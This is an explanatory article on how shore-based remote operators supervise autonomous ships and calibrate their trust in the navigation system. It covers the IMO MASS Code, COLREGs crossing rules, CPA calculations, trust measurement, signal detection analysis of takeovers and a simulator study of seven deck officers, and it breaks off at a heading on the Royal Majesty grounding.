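# Calibrating remote operators' trust in autonomous ship navigation

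## Supervising an autonomous ship from shore

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to some degree, operate without human control. Some carry a crew and some do not. When nobody on board is navigating, remote operators usually supervise the ship from a shore facility called a remote operation centre. Each operator monitors one or more ships and can take control if needed. When the ship steers itself, the operator mostly watches, and the hard part is judging when the navigation system is about to do something wrong and taking over only then. The operator's trust in the system, and how well that trust matches what the system can do, affect both the decision to take over and the decision to leave the system alone.

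### Degrees of autonomy

Most descriptions of these ships start from a four-step scale drawn up by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping. IMO (2018) endorsed a preliminary version for a review of how its existing treaties would apply to such ships. The wording in IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, an overview page, comes to this:

- Degree one: the ship has automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate it and stand ready to take control.
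- Degree two: someone at another location controls the ship, and seafarers on board can take over.
- Degree three: someone at another location controls the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The scale combines where the people are with who makes the decisions, so a ship that navigates itself under supervision does not fit into a single degree. It looks like a degree-four ship until the operator takes over, when it becomes a degree-three ship, and it may switch back and forth several times in one voyage. The definitions in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) use "modes of operation" instead. A function is autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and the mode can change between phases of a voyage.

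Trust calibration is an issue when a remote operator supervises an autonomous ship, because the operator has to judge a machine's decisions. An operator who steers the ship directly has to trust the cameras and the data link, but has no machine plan to accept or reject. A ship that nobody watches has no operator whose trust could be calibrated. The Code leaves little room for such a ship, because a human master is responsible for the ship in every mode, and remote operators in charge of autonomous functions should always be able and prepared to take them over. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) describes how navigators who used to avoid collisions themselves now supervise a system that avoids them.

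### One encounter, step by step

Suppose a small container ship is heading north along a wide fjord at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) with nobody on its bridge. A ferry leaves the eastern shore and heads west at 9 knots.

The container ship first detects the ferry with its radar, its cameras and its receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. Software merges their data into a single track. Mistakes can start at this stage, for instance when a small boat has no AIS transmitter and gives a weak radar echo.

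The software then projects both tracks forward and sends the operator a conflict alert if the ships would pass too close. Early alerts produce more false alarms because the software has to predict further ahead, and ships may change course in that time. Alerting later reduces false alarms but leaves the operator less time to act. Under IMO's Code, an alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences of the situation and decide what to do.

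The system proposes a manoeuvre with the alert or shortly after it. A simple display draws the manoeuvre as a new line on the electronic chart, next to the original route. The line shows where the ship will go but not why, so the operator has to infer whether the system has detected, say, the fishing boat behind the ferry. Designers can provide more detail by showing the operator what the system has detected, what it plans and why, which is called decision transparency.

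The operator then has perhaps a minute or two before the manoeuvre begins. In that time, the operator, who may have been looking at a different ship when the alert sounded, must find the right display, read the traffic, form some idea of a good solution and compare it with the system's. In the arrangement most relevant here, the ship carries out the plan when the time runs out unless the operator intervenes.

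The operator must therefore decide whether to take over, and doing nothing is also a decision. Under the Code, the override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it overrides, and immediate in effect. An operator who lets the plan run has to keep watching, because the ferry may do something unexpected and a later takeover starts with less room. Taking over is not a safe default either, since an operator with two minutes' knowledge of the traffic can reject a sound plan and steer the ship into trouble that the plan would have avoided.

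### Who gives way

The operator judges the plan by comparing it with the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. The simulator experiments rely heavily on crossing encounters, which Rules 15 to 17 govern when the ships are in sight of one another.

Rule 15 covers two power-driven ships whose paths cross with a risk of collision. The ship that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way vessel, which must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead of the other. Rule 16 requires it to take early and substantial action to keep well clear. Under Rule 17, the other ship, called the stand-on vessel, should hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking proper action, and must do so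 once the two are so close that the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision.

The ferry from the eastern shore is on the container ship's starboard side, so the container ship gives way, typically by turning to starboard and passing behind the ferry. If the ferry came from the western shore, the container ship would be the stand-on vessel and should hold its course. This second case is hard to supervise because, on a plain chart display, a system that holds course to comply with Rule 17 looks the same as one that has failed to detect the ferry.

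With three ships, the rules can conflict. A ship may have to give way to one vessel while a second vessel is supposed to give way to it, and it can't both turn and hold its course. The wording is also deliberately loose. Vasanthan and colleagues at DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses ships and their equipment, point to terms such as "ample time", "readily apparent" and "good seamanship". Research groups have tried to turn the rules into testable criteria, some with formal logic and some with penalty scores, but Vasanthan and colleagues still regard the conversion as challenging. Two competent navigators can therefore disagree about whether a plan needs correcting, and any experiment that scores operators as right or wrong has to account for such disagreement.

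### Closest point of approach

Navigators put a number on an encounter with the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance that will separate two ships if both keep their present course and speed. Alongside it they use the time remaining until that point. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, the time is

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

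and the CPA is the length of **r** + **v**t.

Suppose the ferry is 3 nautical miles north and 3 nautical miles east of the container ship when the alert appears. Relative to the container ship, the ferry is moving west at 9 knots and south at 12 knots, for a combined speed of 15 knots. The formula gives a CPA of 0.6 nautical miles, about 1.1 kilometres, a little under 17 minutes later. The container ship would cross ahead of the ferry, a manoeuvre it should avoid under Rule 15.

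Now let the container ship slow to 6 knots, so that it passes behind the ferry instead. The result depends a good deal on when it does so:

| Container ship's action | CPA (nautical miles) | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 12 knots | 0.60 | ahead of the ferry |
| Slows to 6 knots at once | 0.83 | behind the ferry |
| Slows after 2 minutes | 0.67 | behind the ferry |
| Slows after 4 minutes | 0.50 | behind the ferry |

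After four minutes' hesitation, the same sensible manoeuvre brings the ships closer together than no manoeuvre at all. These calculations assume that the ship changes speed instantly. A real ship slows gradually, so the margins after slowing would be smaller. The COLREGs set no minimum distance for the closest point of approach (CPA). Half a mile may be routine in a busy fjord but alarming in open sea, and a navigator who knows the waters will judge the same distance differently from one who doesn't. Navigators use the term "close-quarters situation" when ships pass so near each other that a collision becomes hard to rule out.

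### Simulators

Researchers can't arrange near-collisions with real ships, so they use simulators. A full-mission simulator reproduces a ship's entire bridge, with working consoles for radar, electronic chart, autopilot, steering and engine control, surrounded by large screens that show the sea, the coast and other traffic. A mathematical model makes the simulated ship turn and slow as a real ship of its size would. Some of these simulators sit on a moving platform, but many are fixed. A part-task simulator covers one job, such as radar work, and a desktop simulator runs on an ordinary computer. In the simplest experiments, participants only watch recorded encounters and answer questions.

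In a simulator study of supervision, every participant can meet the same encounter up to the moment of taking over, because the system is steering. In studies of ordinary ship handling, runs diverge within minutes because each navigator's choices change the traffic situation. Experimenters also don't need a working autonomous navigation system. They can script good and bad manoeuvres in advance and have the simulator's autopilot follow them. The simulation then only has to convince a human navigator, which is easier than feeding realistic sensor data to software.

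The stakes and the long uneventful hours before most alerts are much harder to reproduce. Participants who come to a laboratory to supervise an autonomous ship expect something to go wrong.

### From the bridge to the shore

An officer on a bridge can feel the ship heel, hear the engine change pitch and look out of the window, and has usually been there for the hour before a problem starts. A remote operator has none of this and works from camera images, a radar picture and a chart sent over a data link.

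Data from the ship reach the operator late, but the delay is probably a minor problem for collision avoidance. A ship at 12 knots moves about six metres per second, so a two-second lag misplaces it by about twelve metres. That error matters alongside a quay but hardly at all when the other ship is three miles away. Operators seem more likely to be hampered by coarse or interrupted pictures, or by coming late to a situation they have not been following. IMO's Code covers both problems in general terms. Under the Code, the link should be adequate for safe operation, with latency, bandwidth and resilience taken into account, and operators should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation before they assume responsibility.

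The Code allows one centre to run several ships, with a separate minimum manning document for each ship and an approved plan for sharing out the watches. If the authorities have approved operators to control a single ship, that approval may need to be reviewed when a second is added. Displays that show alerts for several ships should let operators sort the alerts by ship and pass selected ships to a colleague's station.

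Many experiments on supervising autonomous ships took place in bridge simulators, with participants trained as deck officers. Like a shore control room, a fixed simulator has no ship motion and shows the sea on a screen. But simulator participants usually have a wide, sharp view without delay and only one ship to supervise. The results therefore probably overestimate a shore operator's chances of understanding an encounter in time. Measuring by how much would require running the same encounters in both settings.

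### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Remote operation is still mostly at the trial stage. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the announcement of the Code, reports a limited number of crewless or remotely operated ships, with a growing number in successful trials. Japan's MEGURI 2040 project, for example, has run trials with four vessels and two remote operation centres.

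The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, applies to cargo ships, and is not mandatory. Under IMO's current timetable, work on a mandatory version falls in 2028, the committee expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Some published accounts say the Code will become mandatory in 2028, and others, including Vasanthan and colleagues, say 2030, but neither year matches this timetable. The 2032 date may also slip. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group that drafted the Code admitted that 2032 was ambitious and kept 2030 as the target for adoption.

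An "experience-building phase" between the voluntary Code and the binding one is meant to supply evidence from actual operations for the mandatory rules. The phase has no framework yet because the working group ran out of time in May, and the committee is due to take it up in December 2026. One subject left for that phase is human-automation interaction, because the committee put off a Saudi Arabian proposal to write it into the Code.

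## What trust and calibration mean, and how they are measured

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition later studies have adopted, treats trust as an attitude. To trust an agent is to expect its help in reaching a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. For a remote operator, the agent is the navigation system, the goal is a safe passage, and the possible loss includes other people's lives. An operator watching a ship tied up at the quay does not need to trust its collision avoidance, because nothing depends on it. This definition separates trust from behaviour. An operator who lets the container ship carry out its plan for passing the ferry may trust the system, but may instead have been busy with another ship, or have meant to take over and run out of time.

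### Trust, reliance and self-confidence

Reliance is the act of leaving the system in control or following its proposal. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude within a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. An operator might believe that the system often misses small wooden boats, feel uneasy about it near a fishing harbour, and intend to take over there. Whether the operator does so also depends on workload, the time left and the effort of taking control.

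Lee and See use the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as their maritime example of misplaced trust. The ship's automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. These events show only that the crew relied on the system, though misplaced trust is a plausible explanation.

Operators' confidence in their own skill is distinct from their trust in automation, and both affect whether they rely on it. In process-control experiments by Lee and Moray, operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the automatic controller was low, and tended to use the controller when their self-confidence was low. So a former ferry captain who knows the fjord may take over where a newcomer with the same trust in the system would not. Lee and See also describe a driving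 study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more when drivers knew the city. Self-confidence can be badly calibrated too. In another experiment, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation modelled on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely what it can do in given conditions. A software update can change it without changing the operator's trust.

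Maritime researchers do not all follow Lee and See's definition. In *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) define human trust in a MASS as a belief about its capability to understand the situation and carry out its task. Under Lee and See's definition, such a belief contributes to trust but is not trust itself. This difference matters for questionnaire design, because the same operator can give quite different answers to "How often will the system be right?" and "How comfortable are you leaving it in control?" Song and colleagues reviewed 105 studies and found that few connected human trust with safety and efficiency.

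### What trust rests on

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on information about its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including how reliably and predictably it has handled encounters so far. Process is how the system works, for instance how the software chooses between turning and slowing down. Operators' trust depends partly on whether they understand that method and think it sound. Purpose is why the designers built the system, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. A system designed for open-sea crossings may be a poor choice among fishing boats in a harbour mouth, even if its record is excellent and its method sound.

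One early theory held that trust in automation starts from performance and matures into something like faith. In a process-control study by Muir and Moray, faith came first, which Lee and See attribute to a written description of the system's purpose that operators received at the outset. A newly qualified remote operator is in much the same position, having a manual and a training course but no encounters by which to judge the system. The three bases of trust can also shift separately. When participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, changes in the system's performance mainly affected their ratings of its performance, while the presence of a fault mostly affected their ratings of process.

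Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, were more concerned with why trust varies between people and occasions. They examined 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the variation into three layers:

- Dispositional trust is the general tendency to trust automation that an operator brings to any system. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, place age and culture in this layer.
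- Situational trust depends on the circumstances. Pearson and colleagues (2016) studied workload and perceived risk as situational factors.
- Learned trust comes from what the operator knows about the system and has experienced with it.

Only learned trust can adjust to what a particular system can do, because the operator's general disposition to trust was there before the system. There is some evidence against the idea that trusting people are careless supervisors. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as an idea to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the automation's capability.

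### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes situations the system handles well from those it handles badly. If the system's capability varies a lot but the operator's trust hardly changes, resolution is poor.

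Specificity describes what the operator's trust applies to. With high functional specificity, an operator can trust the system's detection of other ships while doubting its choice of manoeuvre. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the system's capability changes, whether because something has broken or the traffic has become harder to navigate.

Suppose the container ship's system decides correctly in 98% of encounters with one other ship and in 70% of encounters with several. Nine encounters in ten are with one other ship, so its overall reliability is

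0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%

An operator who expects the system to be right 95% of the time in all traffic is almost perfectly calibrated on average. But over 1,000 encounters, this operator expects 45 errors in the 900 two-ship encounters, where the system will make 18, and 5 errors in the 100 multi-ship encounters, where it will make 30. The operator therefore trusts the system too little in the easy encounters and far too much in the hard ones.

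Other operators could be wrong in other ways:

| Expected success, two-ship | Expected success, multi-ship | Expected success, overall | Calibration and resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95.0% | Calibrated on average, no resolution |
| 96% | 90% | 95.4% | Calibrated on average, weak resolution |
| 88% | 60% | 85.2% | Ten points too low throughout, good resolution |
| 98% | 70% | 95.2% | Calibrated for both kinds, good resolution |

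Resolution is especially useful when an operator doesn't have time to check every plan closely. If the operator can examine only 100 of the 1,000 plans, a random selection would include about 5 of the 48 bad ones, while selecting the multi-ship encounters would include 30. The other 70 multi-ship plans are sound, so the lower success rate in these encounters is a reason to check the plans more carefully, but not to take over every time.

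Calibration on average also depends on the mix of traffic. If the ship moves to a strait where four encounters in ten involve several ships, the system's overall reliability falls to 86.8%, even though the software is unchanged. The operator who expects 95% everywhere then overtrusts the system. An operator who knows the two separate figures can still use them on the new route, provided the system handles each kind of encounter as well there as it did before.

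Studies disagree on how specific people's trust is. In the process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 studies, describes an experiment in which one inaccurate system lowered people's trust in similar but independent systems and made them check those systems more. The survey also reports that people in some studies trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little, which is what weak resolution would produce.

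### Ratings, questionnaires, behaviour and physiology

The simplest way to measure trust during a simulator run is to ask one question, such as "How much do you trust the system now?", with answers on a scale from 1 to 7 or, in some studies, on a slider. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) collected repeated ratings in a driving simulator to follow how trust developed. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which ratings at each moment reflected trust better than a rating at the end.

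A single rating depends heavily on how each participant understands the word "trust", and there are no other items to average out a careless answer. The rating also cannot separate doubts about how the system works from doubts about how well it has performed. Asking about trust repeatedly may change what the experimenter wants to observe, because the operator will probably watch the system more critically. If the operator has two minutes to judge a manoeuvre, answering also takes up some of that time.

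Researchers usually give longer questionnaires after the run. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* reproduces a 19-item questionnaire by Körber (2019). Participants respond to statements such as "The system works reliably" and "I trust the system". Others concern whether they understood why things happened, whether the developers take their well-being seriously, and whether they have used similar systems before. With several items on each subject, researchers can analyse performance, process and purpose separately, but Wischnewski and colleagues found that few do. Adding up all 19 answers would mix an operator's attitude to this ship with their familiarity with such systems and their attitude to automation in general.

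A published questionnaire may not measure what it is meant to measure. Körber's questionnaire meets 8 of the 13 criteria on the database's checklist. He defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions, but the reviewers judged that the final items do not capture trust in that sense. They also found no follow-up test of whether the items group together as intended, and noted that Körber added two items after the analysis.

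Questionnaires capture static aspects of trust and miss how it changes, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. This is the larger problem for research on ship encounters. If a run contains four good manoeuvres and one alarming one, a score at the end will not show when trust fell or whether it had started to recover. Shorter questionnaires help, and one maritime study used only five items, few enough to repeat between encounters.

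Researchers can also infer trust from behaviour, such as whether people follow the system's advice, how much work they hand over to it, how long they take to decide and how closely they monitor it. This doesn't interrupt the people being studied, and some researchers consider it more objective than asking them. But it doesn't show the reason for the behaviour. An operator who leaves a plan alone may trust the system, may have checked the plan and found it sound, or may not have noticed the alert.

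People's behaviour sometimes differs from their stated attitudes. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred an automated aid to a human one but were more likely to reject the automated aid's help. Wischnewski and colleagues' survey includes an experiment in which participants rated a more human-like system as more benevolent but relied on it no differently. In either case, a researcher who measured only behaviour or only attitudes would have been misled.

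Physiological measures include skin conductance, heart rate, eye movements and brain activity. Sensors can record these continuously, capturing changes that a questionnaire would miss. According to Li and colleagues, lower skin conductance goes with higher trust, but it also suggests lower mental load and less emotional arousal, which makes it hard to interpret for operators. A close pass in heavy traffic raises load and arousal however much the operator trusts the system, and a bored operator's readings might look like a trusting operator's. Some researchers have trained software to estimate drivers' trust from several such signals. But the software needs trust scores to learn from, and if those come from a questionnaire, the estimates will have the same faults as the questionnaire.

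For autonomous ships, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes combining questionnaires, behavioural indicators and measures of brain activity. Agreement between the measures strengthens the case that they all reflect trust, but if they disagree, the researcher still has to decide which to rely on.

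### Comparing a rating with a reliability

A trust rating can't be compared directly with a system's reliability, because the two have no common unit. If an operator gives a rating of 4 out of 7 to a system that is right 95% of the time, the rating does not by itself show distrust. Stretching the scale to run from 0 to 100% would turn the 4 into 50%, but hardly anyone who picks the middle of the scale means that the system is right half the time. The step from 3 to 4 also may not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7. Operators may use the scale differently too, with one reserving 7 for a system that has never failed and another giving it to any system that usually works.

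How much trust a success rate justifies also depends on the stakes. A 95% success rate is excellent for restaurant recommendations but worrying for collision avoidance, where it means one bad decision in twenty. An operator who gives such a collision-avoidance system a trust rating of 4 may understand its reliability well.

Most of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed avoid this problem by comparing groups. One group works with a more reliable system and another with a less reliable one, and the researchers infer calibration if the first group reports more trust. This shows that people can tell the systems apart, but not whether either group trusts its system too much. For example, average trust ratings of 6.5 for the more reliable system and 6.2 for the less reliable one would count as calibration if the difference were statistically significant, even though the second group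 might be trusting a system it should be watching closely.

Other studies expose the same people to several levels of reliability and calculate how closely their trust correlates with it. Wischnewski and colleagues prefer this method, but correlation also misses some errors. The expectations of the operator in the table who expects 88% and 60% change by exactly as much as the system's real performance, but they are ten points too low in every encounter. Someone who overreacts to each change can also show a strong correlation, as Merritt and colleagues acknowledged about their own measure of this type.

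Researchers can also compare behaviour with an ideal. Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either by checking the images themselves or by delegating them to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images it made sense to delegate. For example, delegating 18 counted as overtrust, and delegating only 10 counted as undertrust. Strictly speaking, this measures whether reliance was appropriate rather than trust itself, because people may also delegate to save effort, as Wischnewski and colleagues note. At sea, the loose wording of the COLREGs makes the ideal harder to establish. Where researchers can agree on one, they can use signal detection measures to score needed and unneeded takeovers separately.

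A more direct method is to ask operators how many of the next 100 encounters the system will handle correctly. The answer is in the same unit as the system's reliability, so researchers can subtract one from the other. In the worked example, they would have to ask about each of the two kinds of traffic separately, because a single overall question would make the operator who expects 95% everywhere look almost perfectly calibrated. In Lee and See's terms, this method measures a belief. An operator can believe that a system is right 98% of the time and still be unwilling to leave it unsupervised when there is a ferry full of people ahead.

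### The objection that trust is too vague

Some researchers think there is a more basic problem than the choice of scale. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that trust in automation, like situation awareness, is a "folk model", an everyday idea that researchers have adopted without a strong scientific basis. They objected in part that claims about trust cannot be proved wrong. For example, an investigator may blame an operator's failure to intervene on overtrust, then cite the same failure as evidence of overtrust.

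Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that a large body of experiments supports these notions. They argued that researchers can measure trust through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and can distinguish it from performance. Lee and See's review includes supporting evidence, such as Lee and Moray's process-control work, in which an equation that tracked changes over time accounted for 60 to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. Claims about trust can also fail a test, because the experiments on whether distrust spreads to independent systems could not have conflicted if the theory were compatible with every result.

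The reply convincingly answers the charge that trust cannot be studied at all, but it is weaker on whether different researchers are studying the same thing. Song and colleagues define trust as a belief, Lee and See as an attitude and Körber as a willingness, and some experiments use the operator's behaviour as the measure of trust. Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) list calibrated, warranted, justified and appropriate trust among the keywords of their review. Ratings and behaviour sometimes diverge, which suggests that the many measures of trust don't always measure the same thing.

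Lee and See raise the related difficulty that trust between people depends partly on the other person's intentions, and a navigation system has none. They answer that automation embodies its designers' intentions, which is presumably why Körber's questionnaire includes items about the developers. *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) treats trusting as something that emerges rather than a quality that designers can build in.

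The statement that a remote operator's trust is "well calibrated" is too vague to test on its own. More specific claims can be tested, such as that an operator expected the system to succeed in 95% of multi-ship encounters when it succeeded in 70%, or that the operator left the system in control in 28 of the 30 encounters where its plan was bad. Neither of these claims implies the other. A trust rating of 4 out of 7 doesn't establish either one without evidence that such ratings predict what operators do.

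## Correct interventions, overreliance and disuse

Whether an operator decided correctly depends on the system's plan as well as on the operator. The plan either needed correcting or it didn't, and the operator either took over or left it alone, so an encounter can end in four ways:

| | Operator takes over in time | Operator leaves the system in control |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover needed | Correct intervention (true positive) | Missed intervention, or overreliance (false negative) |
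| Takeover not needed | Needless takeover, or disuse (false positive) | Appropriate reliance (true negative) |

A takeover that comes too late to prevent the danger counts as missed. Over many encounters, researchers summarise the outcomes with these proportions:

- sensitivity = correct interventions ÷ all encounters that needed a takeover
- specificity = plans rightly left alone ÷ all encounters that needed no takeover
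- accuracy = right decisions of both kinds ÷ all encounters

An operator who takes over every time has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. An operator who never takes over has the reverse, but may still look accurate. In the earlier container ship example, 48 of 1,000 plans were bad, so an operator who never took over would be right 95.2% of the time.

### The threshold for taking over

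Accepting a bad plan usually does far more harm than overriding a good one. An operator's threshold for taking over should therefore be well below an estimated 50% chance that the plan is wrong. The exact threshold depends on how much harm each error would do.

Let C_F be the cost of a needless takeover, such as delay and attention taken from other ships. Let C_M be the cost of letting a bad plan run, and let p be the probability that the plan is bad, given everything the operator knows. Taking over costs C_F if the plan was sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Leaving the system alone costs C_M if the plan was bad, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Taking over is the cheaper choice when

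p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a missed error does 50 times as much harm as a needless takeover, an operator should take over when the probability of an error exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. An operator who is 97% sure that a plan is sound should still override it.

The operator should compare the 2% threshold with p, the probability that the plan is bad, after checking the plan. The container ship's system makes a bad decision in 2% of encounters with one other ship and in 30% of encounters with several, so an operator who used the probability before checking would intervene every time. Suppose a quick check passes 95% of sound plans and 20% of bad ones. A two-ship plan that passes then has a 0.4% chance of being bad, and the operator should leave it alone. A multi-ship plan that passes still has an 8% chance of being bad, so the operator should take over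 even though the plan looks fine.

That advice holds only if needless takeovers do little harm. If one needless takeover in ten does as much damage as a missed error, C_F is at least a tenth of C_M and the threshold rises to 9% or more, which is high enough that the operator should not override the multi-ship plan. How ready operators should be to intervene therefore depends heavily on how often their own interventions go wrong.

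### Skill and readiness

Two operators can differ in how well they recognise bad plans or in how readily they step in. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these differences, whereas sensitivity alone does not.

Imagine that each plan gives the operator an impression of how bad it is, on a numerical scale. The impressions from sound plans form a bell curve, and those from bad plans form another of the same width, centred higher up. The curves overlap because some sound plans look odd and some bad ones look fine. The operator takes over whenever the impression passes a cut-off, called the criterion. A low criterion means that the operator intervenes readily. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the operator's ability to tell bad plans from sound ones. Its symbol is d′ (pronounced "d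 prime"), and researchers calculate it as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is one minus specificity. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28.

Operator A takes over from 90% of bad plans and 50% of sound ones, while Operator B takes over from 50% of bad plans and 10% of sound ones. Both have a d′ of 1.28, which means they distinguish bad plans from sound ones equally well and differ only in how readily they intervene. If half the plans are bad, both are right 70% of the time.

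With a more realistic share of bad plans, the two no longer look alike. Here they supervise the container ship through 1,000 encounters:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans caught, out of 48 | 43 | 24 |
| Sound plans overridden, out of 952 | 476 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 52% | 88% |
| Total cost if C_M is 50 times C_F | 716 | 1,295 |
| Total cost if C_M is 10 times C_F | 524 | 335 |

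Harm is measured in units of one needless takeover. B is far more accurate than A, but B's mistakes do nearly twice as much harm as A's if a missed error is 50 times as bad as a needless takeover. B becomes the better supervisor if a missed error is less than about 20 times as bad.

Trust is an attitude towards the system, and it plausibly affects the criterion. If a training course persuades A to trust the system more in all kinds of traffic, A will behave more like B, overriding fewer sound plans but missing more bad ones, without getting better at telling them apart. A would need trust with better resolution to make fewer errors of both kinds.

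### Seven officers in Storfjorden

Two researchers in Norway measured sensitivity and specificity in people supervising an autonomous ship. They selected eight situations from 1,010 recorded ferry crossings in Storfjorden, in the north-west of the country, and rebuilt them in a full-mission simulator. Seven second-year deck officers each completed all eight in random order, making 56 runs. The officers supervised an 80-metre container feeder in a part of the fjord that is three to four nautical miles wide, where coastal ferries leave every half hour.

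The officer came onto the bridge only when the system reported a possible conflict, and then had one to two minutes before the ship began its manoeuvre. An extra chart display showed the original route and the planned deviation, drawn as a dotted red line, but not the reasons for the deviation. The researchers had scripted the plans, some good and some dangerous or clumsy. In some runs, the plan was to hold course and speed.

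Three experts independently assessed the manoeuvres. The researchers' method excludes any scenario on which the experts disagree. This avoids the problem of the COLREGs' loose wording, but it also removes borderline cases, which are probably among the hardest to supervise.

The officers made good decisions in simple traffic but worse ones when more ships were around. When there is one ferry to avoid and the red line bends to starboard, an officer can infer that the system has detected the ferry and is giving way. The same line is harder to interpret in busier traffic. Accuracy varied widely between scenarios. In scenario 8, all seven officers took over and were right to do so. In scenario 5, five of the seven took over from a plan that the experts considered sound, so accuracy was only 0.29. One ferry in scenario 5 gave way to a larger cruise ship even though the ferry was the stand-on vessel,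 so an officer who expected every ship to follow Rule 15 would have misread the traffic.

Two of the five needless takeovers in scenario 5 led to close-quarters situations. The officers responsible didn't notice, and in interviews afterwards they said they believed their actions and their grasp of the situation had been adequate. If a close-quarters situation caused by the operator is as bad as a missed error, this rate would put C_F at 0.4 times C_M and the threshold for taking over at about 29%. Five takeovers in one awkward scenario are far too few to estimate the ratio reliably, but they show that a needless takeover can be dangerous.

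The officers also differed widely. One intervened in seven of the eight runs and another in only two. How well each officer did can be worked out from the published totals. Across all 56 runs, true positives equalled true negatives and false positives equalled false negatives, so exactly half the runs, and therefore four of the eight scenarios, needed a takeover.

The officer who intervened seven times had a sensitivity of 100%, so four of the seven takeovers were needed. This officer left only one of the four sound plans alone, which gives a specificity of 25% and an accuracy of 62.5%. The officer who intervened twice must have done so once in scenario 8, where everyone rightly took over. If the other takeover was needed too, this officer had a sensitivity of 50%, a specificity of 100% and an accuracy of 75%. If it was not needed, the figures are 25%, 75% and 50%.

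The two officers resemble operators A and B. But with only four scenarios of each kind, a single decision changes an officer's sensitivity or specificity by 25 percentage points. These measures are too coarse to show whether the officers differed in skill as well as in readiness to intervene.

The researchers suggest that some officers intervened quickly out of mistrust, while others may have relied on the system too much. The interviews cast some doubt on the first explanation, because several officers who took over needlessly said they had wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. They apparently agreed with the plan but did not want to wait for it, yet each of their takeovers counts as a false positive. A count of needless takeovers can therefore overstate how often operators reject a system's judgement.

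The officers also rated how well they had understood the reasoning behind the system's proposals. These ratings had no clear connection with how often the officers intervened or how accurate they were, although with only seven officers, just a very strong connection would have been detectable.

These takeover rates are a poor guide to those in a working remote operation centre. Half the plans were bad, far more than any system fit for service would produce, and an officer who noticed this after a few runs had good reason to intervene freely. The officers were also new to supervising such a system, and the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult encounters. The two unnoticed close-quarters situations are harder to attribute to these test conditions, because a high share of bad plans might make an officer too eager to take over but wouldn't stop the officer from noticing the result.

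### Overreliance, complacency and automation bias

Overreliance is an outcome in which the system stays in control when someone should have overridden it. Several other terms, often used interchangeably, describe possible reasons for this. Complacency means monitoring the automation less closely than the situation warrants because it seems to be working well. Automation bias means giving the automation's output too much weight relative to other evidence, or not looking for other evidence. Loss of situation awareness means that the operator no longer has a correct picture of what is happening.

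The reasons can occur separately. An operator busy with a second ship can lose track of the first without being complacent about it, and complacency does no harm as long as the system happens to be right. The reasons also need different remedies. A rule about checking the radar more often won't help an operator who sees contrary evidence on it and explains it away.

Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about circular explanations applies to overreliance as much as to trust. The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* is a good case for testing these notions because the official finding lists overreliance as a cause and investigators recorded in detail what each officer saw and did.

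### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

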